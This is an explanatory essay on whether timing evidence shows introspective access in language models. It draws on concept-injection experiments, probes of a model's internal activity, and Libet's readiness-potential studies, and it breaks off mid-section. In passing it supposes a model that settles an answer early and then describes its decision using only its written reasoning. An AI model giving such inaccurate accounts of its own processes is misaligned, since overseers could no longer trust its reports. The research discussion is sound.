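# What timing evidence can and cannot show about introspective access in neural networks

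## What introspective access means and how timing is used as evidence for it

A system has introspective access to one of its own states when its report about that state depends on the state through an internal route, rather than through reading its own output. Researchers who look for such access in language models often argue from timing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that someone might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one. While the model wrote its answer, Lindsey added a pattern associated with the word "constellations" to its internal activity. The answer opened with "Yes, I detect an injected thought!" and named constellations only in the next sentence. On trials without an injection, the model answered that it detected nothing.

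When the model wrote "yes", its answer contained no word about stars that it could have used as a clue. Lindsey concludes that the immediacy "implies that the mechanism underlying this detection must take place internally". The behaviour is unreliable, appearing in about a fifth of trials at the best settings. But if the inference holds even for those trials, a model's statements about itself can sometimes serve as measurements of what is happening inside it. Otherwise, they may be no more informative than guesses by anyone who has read the same transcript.

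### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software then adds the new token to the sequence and runs the computation again to choose the next one.

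The scores come out of a stack of layers, several dozen in most current models. At each token the model carries a running internal state, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream, and every layer reads that state and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

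h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the state after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the state once attention has made its addition. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, treats each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a key and a value for every token and compares the keys with a query from the current token. The closeness of each match sets a weight, and the weighted sum of the values goes into the current token's state. Researchers call all these internal numbers activations.

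The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache matters for timing evidence because it is one of two routes by which an internal event at one token can affect a later token. The event can change what is stored in the cache, which the model uses directly when it processes later tokens. It can also change which token is sampled, and that token becomes part of the text, which serves as input to the model and is visible to outside observers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that uses this difference by applying the injection only while the model builds the cache for the first turn of a conversation. If the text stays the same, any effect on a later answer has to come through the cache.

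Timing studies need ways to read and change a network's activations. Researchers can read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the activations, such as whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or negative. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the fact, but the network may never use that information.

Concept injection means adding the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's internal state and asking the model about that state. Lindsey obtained the pattern for a word by recording the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word and subtracting the average activations for other words.

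### Access and self-inference

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as its example of access. People can know they are hungry without studying their own behaviour, while everyone else has to rely on their expression, what they say or physiological measurements. Self-inference means working out one's own state from one's visible behaviour or text, as an outside observer could. Someone who notices that they have been snapping at colleagues and concludes that they must be hungry is using self-inference.

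For language models, the standard example of self-inference is sampling temperature. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. It reports that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But any reader can see that high-temperature text tends to be odder than low-temperature text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares models judging their own temperature with models judging one another's. Models had no advantage in judging themselves, and neither kind of judgement beat chance. When a model does guess correctly, the causal process that Comsa and Shanahan require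 can still be present, but it runs through the text, since the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence shaped the guess.

Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process must yield information about the system's internal states more reliably than an outsider could obtain it with the same amount of computation or less. This requirement compares observers, whereas introspective access concerns the route by which information reaches a report. A report can draw on an internal route and still contain only what a careful reader of the transcript could have guessed. Timing is evidence about the route, but testing for privileged access requires a text-only reader, a control judge that sees the same text as the model and none of its activations. On the evidence so far, Barez and colleagues judge privileged access to be possible for certain tasks under favourable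 conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey defines a stricter standard, "introspective awareness", which requires a model's description of its own state to meet four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

Accuracy means that the model's description of its state is true. Models give inaccurate descriptions when, for example, they claim knowledge they do not have. Timing cannot establish accuracy, since an early report can be wrong as easily as a late one. Checking accuracy requires an independent record of the state, which injection supplies because experimenters know what they injected.

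A model's description of its own state is grounded if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer merely because training taught it the phrase, and Lindsey counts that report as accurate but ungrounded. Timing can rule out a state as the cause of a report if the state arose after the report. An earlier state may still have had nothing to do with the report, so testing whether it was a cause requires changing the state and seeing whether the report changes.

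Internality means that the state's influence on the description does not pass through the model's sampled output. If an experimenter's injection makes a model obsess about a subject, the model may notice the obsession from the first few sentences it writes, and Lindsey does not count that as introspective. Timing bears most directly on this criterion, because a model cannot use text it has not yet written as evidence. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) inject a concept at one of ten token positions while keeping the visible text identical. They ask the model which position they changed, if any, and score only the first token of its answer, before it has written anything it could consult. Three models still picked the right position far more often than the 10% expected from guessing, though the researchers had screened the concepts for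 working well.

Introspective access consists of grounding and internality. A report can therefore be partly wrong and still show access to something. For example, a model that correctly reports an injection but names the wrong concept may have access only to the fact that an injection occurred.

Metacognitive representation is the hardest of the four to establish. The model must register the fact about its own state before or while it reports it, so the state can't simply produce the words directly. Lindsey imagines an experimenter who stimulates neurons that drive a model to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The report is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model did not register the state until it had produced the word.

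In the constellations case, the "yes" is stronger evidence than the word "constellations", because a push towards talking about stars explains the "yes" much less easily than the noun. An early "yes" is therefore some evidence of metacognitive representation, though Lindsey presents it only as indirect evidence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, grant that models detect injections and ask what this detection involves. The model could be representing its own states, or it could only be sensitive to irregularity, which it then reports. Both would produce the "yes" at the same moment, so timing cannot distinguish between them.

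### Two arguments from timing

Argument A starts from an early report, and the constellations case is an instance of it.

1. The model reports a certain state at a certain moment, and it makes such reports when the state is present and not when it is absent.
2. Up to that moment, the text contains no evidence of the state.
3. Information about the state can reach the report only through the text or through an internal route.
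4. Therefore the report depends on the state through an internal route.

Premise 3 follows from how a transformer works, provided that the experimenter does not hint at the answer in some other way. Premise 2 most needs testing. Lindsey had another language model judge whether each answer claimed a detection before it mentioned the injected word. This check is reasonable but coarse, because words can reveal a concept without naming it. The injection acted on every token of the answer, so an answer might drift towards the vocabulary of night skies several words before it says "constellations". Such output leakage, in which information about an internal state gets into the text, could let the model infer the injection from its own words, which the argument needs to rule out. A text-only reader can test for leakage by trying to tell injected trials from uninjected ones using only the words that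 precede the report. If the reader succeeds, premise 2 is false.

Some designs guarantee premise 2 by making the report the first token, as in the position task of Zou and colleagues, so that the model has no output of its own to read. The inference then depends on premise 1, and in particular on whether the token is a report at all. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), injection can by itself shift a model towards affirmative answers, which confounds any test with a yes-or-no question. Such a model would say "yes" promptly, and more often on injected trials, without reporting anything about its state.

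Argument B starts from an early internal signal.

1. At a certain moment, a probe can read the model's later answer from its activations.
2. The model writes that answer, or reports on it, only some time afterwards.
3. What the probe reads is a decision the model has already settled, or something it already knows.
4. Therefore the model had decided, or knew, before it wrote.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, argue along these lines about models that write out their reasoning before they act. They used a simple probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, meaning an external program such as a search engine or a calculator. The probe was highly accurate using activations from just before the first token of reasoning, and they took this as evidence that the decision precedes the visible deliberation. To add evidence beyond timing, they also pushed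 the activations towards or away from a tool call. This flipped the model's choice in a share of cases that varied widely with the model and the benchmark.

Premise 3 most needs testing, because many things besides a decision can predict an answer. A probe on the last token of the prompt may be detecting that none of the available tools suits the request, which is a fact about the prompt, or a leaning that the reasoning could still overturn. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) adds a third possibility, imminent emission. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, whether or not the model will settle on that candidate. On one set of puzzles, the paper's probes were far better at recovering the wrong candidate about to be written than the eventual answer. With a different model, task and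 type of probe, the eventual answer was easier to recover, so imminent emission does not explain every early readout. A settled decision implies commitment, a point after which rerunning the process from there would give the same outcome. A probe cannot locate that point because it does not rerun the process.

Argument B also doesn't establish introspective access, even if premise 3 is true. It shows that a state came before a report, but not that the report drew on that state. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information that later computation never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. A model might settle on an answer early and then, when asked when it decided, base its account entirely on its own written reasoning.

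Neuroscientists have disputed an inference of the same form as the one in argument B since 1983, when Benjamin Libet reported that brain activity begins before people feel the intention to move.

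## Libet's experiment and the trouble with dating an intention

Before people voluntarily move a hand, electrical activity slowly builds up at the scalp. This readiness potential, which Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke described in 1965, can begin a second or more before the movement. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked whether people also become aware of wanting to move that far ahead. For each movement, they needed to time both the start of the brain activity and the feeling of wanting to move, and later researchers have disputed both timings.

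### The 1983 experiment

Libet and colleagues tested six right-handed college students, though the recordings of one were mostly unusable. Each student looked at the centre of a small round screen while a spot of light travelled around its edge once every 2.56 seconds. The edge was marked like a clock face, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms). Participants let the spot go round once and then flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, the experimenters told them to let the urge "appear on its own at any time without any preplanning".

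Electrodes on the forearm picked up the start of muscle activity, which served as time zero. A few seconds later, the participant reported where the spot had been at a particular moment. In some series of 40 trials, this was when they first became aware of wanting to move (W). In others, it was when they became aware of actually moving (M). In a control series without movement, the experimenter delivered a faint pulse to the back of the hand at irregular times, and participants reported where the spot had been when they felt it (S). Because the experimenter knew when each pulse had come, these reports could be used to measure how far off a participant's dating was.

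On average, participants placed W 204 ms before the muscle activity, M 86 ms before it, and S 47 ms before the pulse that caused it. Libet and colleagues treated the error in S as a bias in reading the clock, and subtracting it puts W at about 150 ms before the muscle activity. They had not expected participants to date the movement before the muscle became active, and suggested that M reflects the brain sending out the command.

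Libet and his colleagues could not measure a readiness potential reliably in a single trial, so they averaged the 40 recordings in each series, aligned at the start of muscle activity. The onset of a signal is the first moment it passes a chosen detection threshold. Here, one investigator judged by eye where the main shift in the averaged curve began, and a second checked the judgement. As an alternative measure of onset, they used the point after which 90% of the area under the curve lay. The lead is the interval between the onset and W. The table gives average times in ms, with W and the onset counted back from the movement.

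| Series of 40 movements | Number of series | W | Onset by eye | Lead, onset by eye | Lead, onset by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements preplanned | 12 | 233 | 1,025 | about 800 | about 500 |
| All spontaneous, earlier main shift | 20 | 192 | 535 | 343 | 333 |
| All spontaneous, later main shift | 5 | 183 | 270 | 87 | 334 |

When onsets were judged by eye, the averaged potential began before the average W in all 37 series, though by only 15 ms in one.

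### What Libet concluded

Libet and colleagues concluded that "cerebral initiation of a spontaneous, freely voluntary act can begin unconsciously". They wrote that the brain "decides" (their quotation marks) to start the act, or at least to prepare it, before the person can report any such decision. They thought this probably applied to other spontaneous acts, but not to acts that people deliberate about first.

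Libet and his colleagues still left consciousness a role, because W came 150 to 200 ms before the movement, which gave a person time to veto it. Some participants said they had felt an urge, suppressed it and waited for another. So even on Libet's account, the onset of the readiness potential does not mark a commitment to move. The averages cannot show how often a build-up ends in a veto, because they include only trials that ended in movement.

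### Decoding studies with longer leads

Critics can attribute a lead of a few hundred milliseconds to errors in reporting W, and a readiness potential does not show which of several actions a person will take. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon et al. (2008) tried to overcome both limitations. Their participants watched letters that changed every half second, pressed a left or right button when they felt the urge, and then identified the letter that was on the screen when they decided. In almost nine trials out of ten, they dated the decision to the second before the press.

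Meanwhile, a scanner recorded blood flow in the brain every two seconds. Soon and colleagues analysed data from 12 people, training a classifier to predict the button from local patterns of activity. Two regions carried information about the coming choice, one at the very front of the brain and one in the parietal cortex, towards the back. The frontal region carried this information 7 seconds before the decision. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the researchers estimated the true lead at up to 10 seconds, which they considered far too long for any reporting error to explain.

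However, the accuracy was low. The review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) gives it as 55–60%, where guessing would yield 50%. This could come from a settled decision that the scanner picks up poorly, or from a slight leaning that often changes before the button press. In a press release carried by the German science news service idw, the experimenters said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a decision prepared in this way could still be reversed.

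Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, achieved much higher accuracy over shorter lead times. They recorded from 1,019 neurons in 12 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients performed Libet's task with a key press and dated the urge (W) to 193 ms before the press on average. As W approached, more and more neurons in the medial frontal cortex raised or lowered their firing rate.

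A classifier then had to distinguish this activity from that of the same neurons 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before W. Fried and colleagues pooled 256 neurons from different patients, all in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements. With these neurons, the classifier's accuracy passed 80% by 700 ms before W. The review *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) gives the lead as 500 ms, after allowing for the 400 ms window over which the classifier measured firing. With 37 neurons recorded together in a single session, accuracy was 73% at 500 ms before W.

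The 80% figure is the classifier's accuracy at detecting that something had changed, which is easier than predicting what the person will do. Three participants also chose which hand to use, and Guggisberg and Mottaz put the accuracy of predicting their choice at about 70% more than a second before W. This is better evidence of a specific choice, but it comes from only 83 neurons or small clusters of neurons.

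All these studies aligned their recordings to an urge or movement that occurred, then examined the activity before it. This outcome alignment leaves out similar activity that wasn't followed by an urge or movement, and it can make accumulating noise look like preparation.

### What shifts the reported time

Lindsey planted concepts in a model, but no one planted the urges of Libet's participants, so there is no independent record to check W against. Researchers have instead tested whether W shifts in response to things that shouldn't affect it.

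If people work out W afterwards from the movement, changing the apparent time of the movement should change W. William Banks and Eve Isham tested this in 2009 in experiments that Triggiani and colleagues describe. Their button gave no sensation of a click, and a beep 5 to 60 ms after the press misled participants about when they had pressed it. Participants placed W later when the beep came later. When they watched their hand on a video delayed by 120 ms, they placed W 44 ms later on average. In an experiment by Hakwan Lau and colleagues, participants placed W 16 ms earlier when they received a magnetic pulse to the brain 200 ms after the movement began.

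Events after a movement can change when a person reports wanting to make it, but not when they actually wanted to. So these participants dated their urges by self-inference to some degree. But a delay of 120 ms moved W by only 44 ms, so the visible movement was probably not the only evidence they used.

W also depends on what people have practised. In Libet's data, it averaged 240 ms before the movement when participants had already done the M series that day, and 191 ms when they had not. *(Non)-experiencing the intention to move* (2023) confirmed that people with experience of reporting M give an earlier W. Dominik and colleagues repeated Libet's whole experiment but left out the training in which participants had learned how accurately they were dating the skin pulse. Their average S was 193 ms later than Libet's, and their average W was 105 ms later.

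The need to attend to the urge is perhaps a bigger problem. Patrick Haggard and Jonathan Cole told participants only after each trial whether to date their intention, their movement or a tone. Triggiani and colleagues report that the three dates were then about the same. People may be able to date an urge separately only if they are watching for it.

Most of these shifts are tens of milliseconds, too small to close a gap of 350 ms. They matter because they cast doubt on what W measures.

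### Asking at random moments

Participants in Libet's task have to watch themselves constantly and report the time of their intention from memory. Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett replaced the clock with tones played at random moments. They told participants to move as soon as they thought of moving, but to cancel the movement if they were already thinking of it when a tone sounded. By this method, the intention was present on average 1.42 seconds before the movement. In a meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments, Braun and colleagues put W, the reported time of the intention, at only 0.122 seconds before the movement.

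Matsuhashi and Hallett took this to mean that people can notice an intention when prompted well before they would report it unprompted. In their experiment the readiness potential began 2.17 seconds before the movement and about 750 ms before the intention, so the order was the same as in Libet's. But their method dated the intention more than a second earlier than unprompted reports do, a far larger shift than any beep has produced.

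Interrupting people with a question can prompt them to consult a state they would otherwise not have noticed. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, also point to a confound in an earlier study. That study found a build-up resembling the readiness potential just before tones at which people said they were preparing to move, but some of those people may have been too close to moving to stop.

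Gavenas and colleagues had students press a key at their own pace, stop if they heard a tone, and say whether they had been preparing to move. They excluded trials in which students pressed the key within 200 ms of the tone, too late to cancel. In the remaining trials, brain activity before the tone did not differ between "yes" and "no" answers. When they counted the late presses as "yes" answers, the build-up in activity reappeared. They conclude that the readiness potential may be accessible to people who are asked about it, but does not mark the start of a conscious intention.

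Guggisberg and Mottaz offer a different explanation for the clock method's late dates. They think an intention builds up gradually, so asking for a single date forces people to choose a cutoff. Someone asked when they decided will probably give the moment they settled the matter, even if they were consciously considering it earlier. When Fahle and colleagues let people signal their inclination to move continuously with a joystick, the signals came much earlier than the times given by the yes-or-no method. The early brain activity might therefore accompany conscious thoughts that participants did not report because the thoughts were not yet final.

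This fits a choice between two buttons better than it fits Libet's spontaneous series, in which participants said each urge came "out of nowhere". Guggisberg and Mottaz themselves say the existing data do not settle the question.

### Where the readiness potential begins

The other date in the comparison, the onset, also depends on how investigators measure it. In the last row of the table, the same recordings give a lead of 87 ms if investigators judge the onset by eye and 334 ms if they use the area under the curve.

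Averaging across trials adds further uncertainty. Fried and colleagues found that some neurons changed their firing gradually within a single trial, while others switched abruptly at a moment that varied between trials. When averaged, these abrupt switches also look like a slow ramp. The ramp starts near the earliest switches, so its start is a poor guide to when firing changes in a typical trial. Libet and his colleagues had considered a similar objection, that a few unusually early trials set the start of the averaged potential. They replied that a few such trials could not produce the fairly steep rise they saw in most spontaneous series, and that some series would have had no such trials, so W would have come before the potential in those series.

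Miller and colleagues found that watching the clock also makes the readiness potential larger, which may make its onset look earlier than it otherwise would. Triggiani and colleagues say that without this effect, the interval between onset and W might disappear or even reverse.

If the readiness potential were the start of what people later feel as an urge, it should begin earlier in trials with an earlier W. Haggard and Martin Eimer found the opposite, and *(Non)-experiencing the intention to move* found no relation. Haggard and Eimer did find that W varied with the lateralized readiness potential, which measures how much more active the motor cortex is on the side controlling the chosen hand. That signal began about 450 ms before W, so it seemed to support Libet's conclusion with a more specific marker, but Schlegel and colleagues later repeated the experiment and found no relationship.

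Brain activity's lead over the reported decision can disappear when a different neural marker is used. Guggisberg and Mottaz describe an experiment on fast oscillations in the motor cortex. Activity for left and right presses began to differ 194 ms before the movement, and the seven participants dated their decision to 255 ms before it. The difference between the two times was not significant.

### The case for the clock method

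Libet and colleagues had several reasons for trusting the reports. Participants could either read off the spot's position or say whether it came before or after a position shown to them later, and both methods gave similar times. They dated W more than 100 ms before M, so they were not just giving the time of the movement. Some also said that a few of their movements had surprised them, with no urge beforehand, which suggests they did not feel obliged to invent one. Using the skin pulse to correct W for errors in reading the clock usually lengthened the readiness potential's lead over W.

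Later work supports parts of this defence. *(Non)-experiencing the intention to move* found that even people with no previous practice distinguish W from M, and concluded that W may reflect the intention to some extent. Braun and colleagues' meta-analysis found an average lead of 479 ms, from only six published studies. Fried and colleagues tested how wrong W could be by shifting every reported time in their data. Roughly as many neurons still changed their activity before W when the shift was up to about 200 ms, but shifts of several hundred milliseconds did not fit the data.

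Guggisberg, Dalal and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Event-Time Introspection*, recorded brain activity while people judged when a sound, a decision or a movement occurred. If people read the time of a decision directly from the experience, judging it should need no brain activity beyond that of deciding. If they reconstruct the time afterwards, the extra activity should peak at or after the movement. The researchers found extra activity at about the time participants reported for the event, in different regions for different events. This suggests that a separate process of introspection runs alongside the decision and can distort the time people report for it.

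An experiment by Schneider and colleagues supports Libet's conclusion without asking people to time their intentions on a clock. They used live scalp recordings to predict when people were about to move, and asked them at that moment what they were thinking. In about 30% of cases the person was not thinking of moving. False alarms could account for half of those. In the other half, about 15% of all cases, the person seems to have been preparing to move without knowing it.

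The defence is right that the readiness potential usually begins before W, the time people report, but its case that W is the moment an intention becomes conscious is much weaker.

### The time of a report and the time it reports

In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne question whether there is a moment at which an intention becomes conscious. They distinguish when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. A historian can write about a treaty before writing about the battle that preceded it, without implying that the treaty came first. Likewise, the brain can represent one event as earlier than another without having processed it earlier.

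Dennett and Kinsbourne also argue that the brain has no single place where everything comes together to become conscious. On a scale of a few hundred milliseconds, there may therefore be no exact instant at which an urge enters awareness. Libet's participants judged that the urge coincided with a particular position of the spot. To make that judgement, the brain has to process both, with different delays, and then relate them. A W of 200 ms before the movement is the time at which participants judged the urge to have occurred, but the brain need not have represented the urge at that instant.

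Triggiani and colleagues separate four times that Libet's argument connects: when the brain state of intending begins, when the person becomes conscious of it, what time they report, and when they make the report. Libet used the readiness potential to place the start of the intention 550 ms before the movement. The time people reported, which they read from a clock, was 200 ms before the movement, though they made the report a few seconds after it. Libet estimated that they became aware of the intention 150 ms before the movement, by assuming that people misdate an urge by as much as they misdate a touch.

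Anyone who uses a report as timing evidence therefore has to say whether they are relying on when the report was made or on the time it gives. When a language model writes early in its answer that it detects an injected thought, the evidence is the position of those words in the output, which software records exactly. If the model instead writes that it had settled on its answer before it began to reason, the time is part of the claim. The model could have inferred that time from its own text, much as Banks and Isham's participants inferred theirs from a beep. To check the claim, the experimenter has to control when the state occurs, as Libet could with the skin pulse but not with the urge.

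## Putting events inside a transformer in order

Software can record a language model's activations as exactly as its words, but the investigator still has to choose how to order the activations. The two options in a transformer are the number of layers a state has passed through and its position in the token sequence, neither of which measures elapsed time.

### Layers and tokens as clocks

The software processes all the tokens in a prompt together, one layer at a time, so the last token reaches layer 10 before the first token reaches layer 50. But once the model starts to write, each new token passes through every layer before the next one exists, so layer 50 at one token comes before layer 10 at the next.

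If the software processed the prompt one token at a time instead of all at once, it would compute the same activations, apart from rounding, in a different order. An investigator who timed these computations would therefore learn more about the software than about the model. The change would not affect which states can influence which others, and an argument from timing must rely on this causal order.

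### Which states can affect which

Each layer computes a token's new state from states that the previous layer produced. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) gives the attention step for layer ℓ and token t, in slightly different symbols, as

query = Wq · h(ℓ−1, t)
keys = Wk · h(ℓ−1, 1…t)
values = Wv · h(ℓ−1, 1…t)

where h(ℓ−1, t) is the state of token t after the previous layer, h(ℓ−1, 1…t) collects the states of all tokens up to t, and the Ws are fixed weights. Only the keys and values bring in earlier tokens, and nothing brings in later tokens or higher layers. Applying this layer after layer gives a general rule: inside the network, the state at layer ℓ and token t can affect only higher layers, at the same token or later ones.

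A late layer can affect an early layer of a later token only by changing what the model writes, because each sampled word enters the first layer as the next token. Within a prompt, a late layer cannot affect the early layers of later tokens, because the words are already fixed.

Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, call this route extremely narrow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, whereas an internal state consists of thousands of numbers. But conveying whether an injection occurred takes only one bit, and conveying which of ten positions it hit takes about 3.3 bits. A single token can carry either, so the route's narrowness does not protect against output leakage.

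The rule affects what models can do. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions. Models failed some of these questions because they completed the first step in too late a layer for the remaining layers to finish the second. Copying the state from the later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of these failures.

Tirosh and colleagues also built models that break the rule. These models pass each chosen word back to the bottom of the stack along with the probabilities of up to 1,024 candidate words. An internal event can then reach the early layers of the next token without leaving a trace in the text. Anyone running a timing test therefore has to check first that the model has the standard design.

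### An injection at layer 37 of 62

Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, numbered 0 to 61. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected concepts at layer 37, where the model was best at both detecting and naming them. Suppose an experimenter adds a concept to the state leaving layer 37 at only the last token of a 100-token prompt, then compares this run with one without the injection. The table shows where the two runs' activations can differ.

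| Layers | Tokens 1–99 | Token 100 | Later tokens, while the words match | Later tokens, once a word differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–36 | identical | identical | identical | can differ, through the text |
| 37 | identical | differ, by injection | identical | can differ, through the text |
| 38–61 | identical | can differ, internally | can differ, internally | can differ, by either route |

The first word of the answer comes from the top layer at token 100. If the injection changes that word, its influence must have passed through layers 38 to 61, which include a component at layer 45 that contributes to detection. At token 101, these layers can also read the keys and values stored for token 100.

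Comparing layers 0 to 36 between the two runs can help detect output leakage. As long as these layers match, the model has received no clue from its own text. A mismatch shows that the words differ, but it does not prove that they reveal anything, since random sampling can also change the words. The comparison still works if the injection continues throughout the answer, as it did in Lindsey's experiment, because only layer 37 and the layers above it differ until a word changes.

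Above layer 37, a difference that appears after the injected and uninjected runs' words diverge could have come through the model's internal state or through the text. The experimenter can separate these routes by supplying the words instead of letting the model choose them. Injecting the concept while supplying the uninjected run's words leaves only the internal route. *Latent Introspection* also isolated this route, by injecting only into the cache for a fixed text. To isolate the text route, the experimenter can supply the injected run's words without an injection.

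Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, used a similar method on arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+4, A=?". The model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote out its steps before answering. At two tokens of the problem, the researchers replaced the activations from layer 12 upwards with those from a version in which B was 2+3. When the model then wrote its own steps, its answer matched that version in all 2,000 test problems. When the researchers supplied the steps for the original problem instead, the answer matched those steps every time.

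In both conditions, an internal route connected the replaced activations to the final answer, but the early result affected the answer only through the written steps. The order of influence shows which routes are possible, but not which ones a model uses.

### Dating the report

The investigator also has to decide when a report occurs. In Lindsey's example, "Yes, I detect an injected thought!", dating the report by its first token places it at "Yes". But an answer that opens with "Yes" could continue "I understand the question, and I notice nothing". A judge who waits for a claim would date the report to the third word, "detect", when the model can already read its own first two words. The judge should also see the answer one word at a time, since later words can affect how the judge interprets earlier ones.

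Requiring a one-word answer removes the ambiguity but can change the behaviour. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* imposed the format "Detection: Yes/No", Gemma3-27B detected fewer injections than when it answered freely. The larger Qwen3-235B did not show this drop.

A third option is to look for the report inside the network. *Latent Introspection* started a Qwen model's answer with "The answer is" and examined the model's 64 layers at that point. It converted each layer's state into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48, approached 100% between layers 58 and 62, and then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. When the prompt included no background document about introspection, the final probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one.

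This model reports the injection before it writes a word if a reading from its middle layers counts as a report, but the word it writes almost never reports the injection. Both readings come from the same token, so they are simultaneous when time is measured in tokens. A high probability of "yes" at layer 60 is best treated as an internal signal, since the remaining layers can still overturn it. It can support argument B, which starts from an early signal, but it is not the early report that argument A requires.

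### How sensitivity alone creates a lead

Suppose an internal signal rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 40 tokens. Two instruments read it, one with noise of 0.1 and the other with noise of 0.3. To keep false alarms equally rare, the investigator sets each instrument's threshold at twice its noise, so 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. On average, the first reading reaches its threshold at token 8 and the second at token 24. The first seems to lead by 16 tokens, although both instruments read the same signal at the same moments.

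In general,

lead = k × (σ₂ − σ₁) / r

where k is the threshold in noise units, σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise levels, and r is the signal's rise per token. Here that is 2 × 0.2 / 0.025 = 16. If the signal took 400 tokens to rise, the false lead would be 160 tokens. If it switched on abruptly, and strongly enough for both instruments to detect, there would be no false lead. The number of runs matters too. Averaging nine runs cuts noise to a third, which would move the second instrument's onset from token 24 to token 8.

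In *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, Rousselet (2024) found the same dependence in simulated brain recordings in which the signal began at 160 ms. Six methods of finding the onset typically placed it 22 to 44 ms too late. For one popular method, the delay was 34 ms with 50 trials per condition and 18 ms with 150. In 32% of simulations, the method with the shortest typical delay placed the onset before the signal began.

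More data does not always make the measured onset earlier. In *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on reading information from brain recordings, the first onset was similar regardless of how many trials were averaged together. The recordings were of responses to pictures, which may rise too steeply for greater sensitivity to change the onset much.

The choice of threshold can change whether a result in a language model seems to come before or after the reasoning. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every token position and layer. They dated each intermediate result to the first token at which a probe on any layer passed 90% accuracy, then repeated the analysis with thresholds of 85% and 95%. The table gives this onset for the value of B in problems like the one above, in tokens from the start of the written reasoning.

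| Model | 85% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | −5 | −5 | +11 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −5 | +10 | +16 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −5 | −5 | +10 |
| Six other models | −5 | −5 | −5 |

For Mistral-Nemo, the best probe before the reasoning reached 91.4%. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% therefore moved the onset by 15 tokens, from before the reasoning to after it had begun, even though the model had not changed. The result for the other six models is much more reliable, because their onset is the same at all three thresholds.

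Relying on a single reading can also produce false onsets. With a threshold of two noise units, noise alone crosses it at about 2% of tokens. If the noise at each token is independent, 40 readings with no signal will include at least one crossing about 60% of the time. Requiring several crossings in a row makes false onsets rarer.

The order of influence also provides a check on the analysis. Activations at tokens before an injection are identical with and without it, so if a probe seems to detect the injection there, the analysis contains a mistake. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* demonstrates this kind of error by deliberately testing a classifier on its own training data. The classifier performed above chance before the picture appeared.

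Selecting trials by their outcome can have a similar effect. *Four common conceptual fallacies in mapping the time course of recognition* (2011) simulated an observer who sorted pictures correctly on most trials but on the rest responded according to brain activity from before the picture appeared. Keeping only the correct trials made this earlier activity differ between the two kinds of picture. An investigator who keeps only a model's correct reports risks the same artefact when the prompts vary.

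### Comparing a probe with a sampled word

Argument B often compares a trained probe with a word the model writes, but the two differ greatly in sensitivity. Kudo and colleagues trained each probe on 10,000 examples to read a single fact. A written word is one choice from the whole vocabulary, and a "yes" answer has to overcome any default towards "no".

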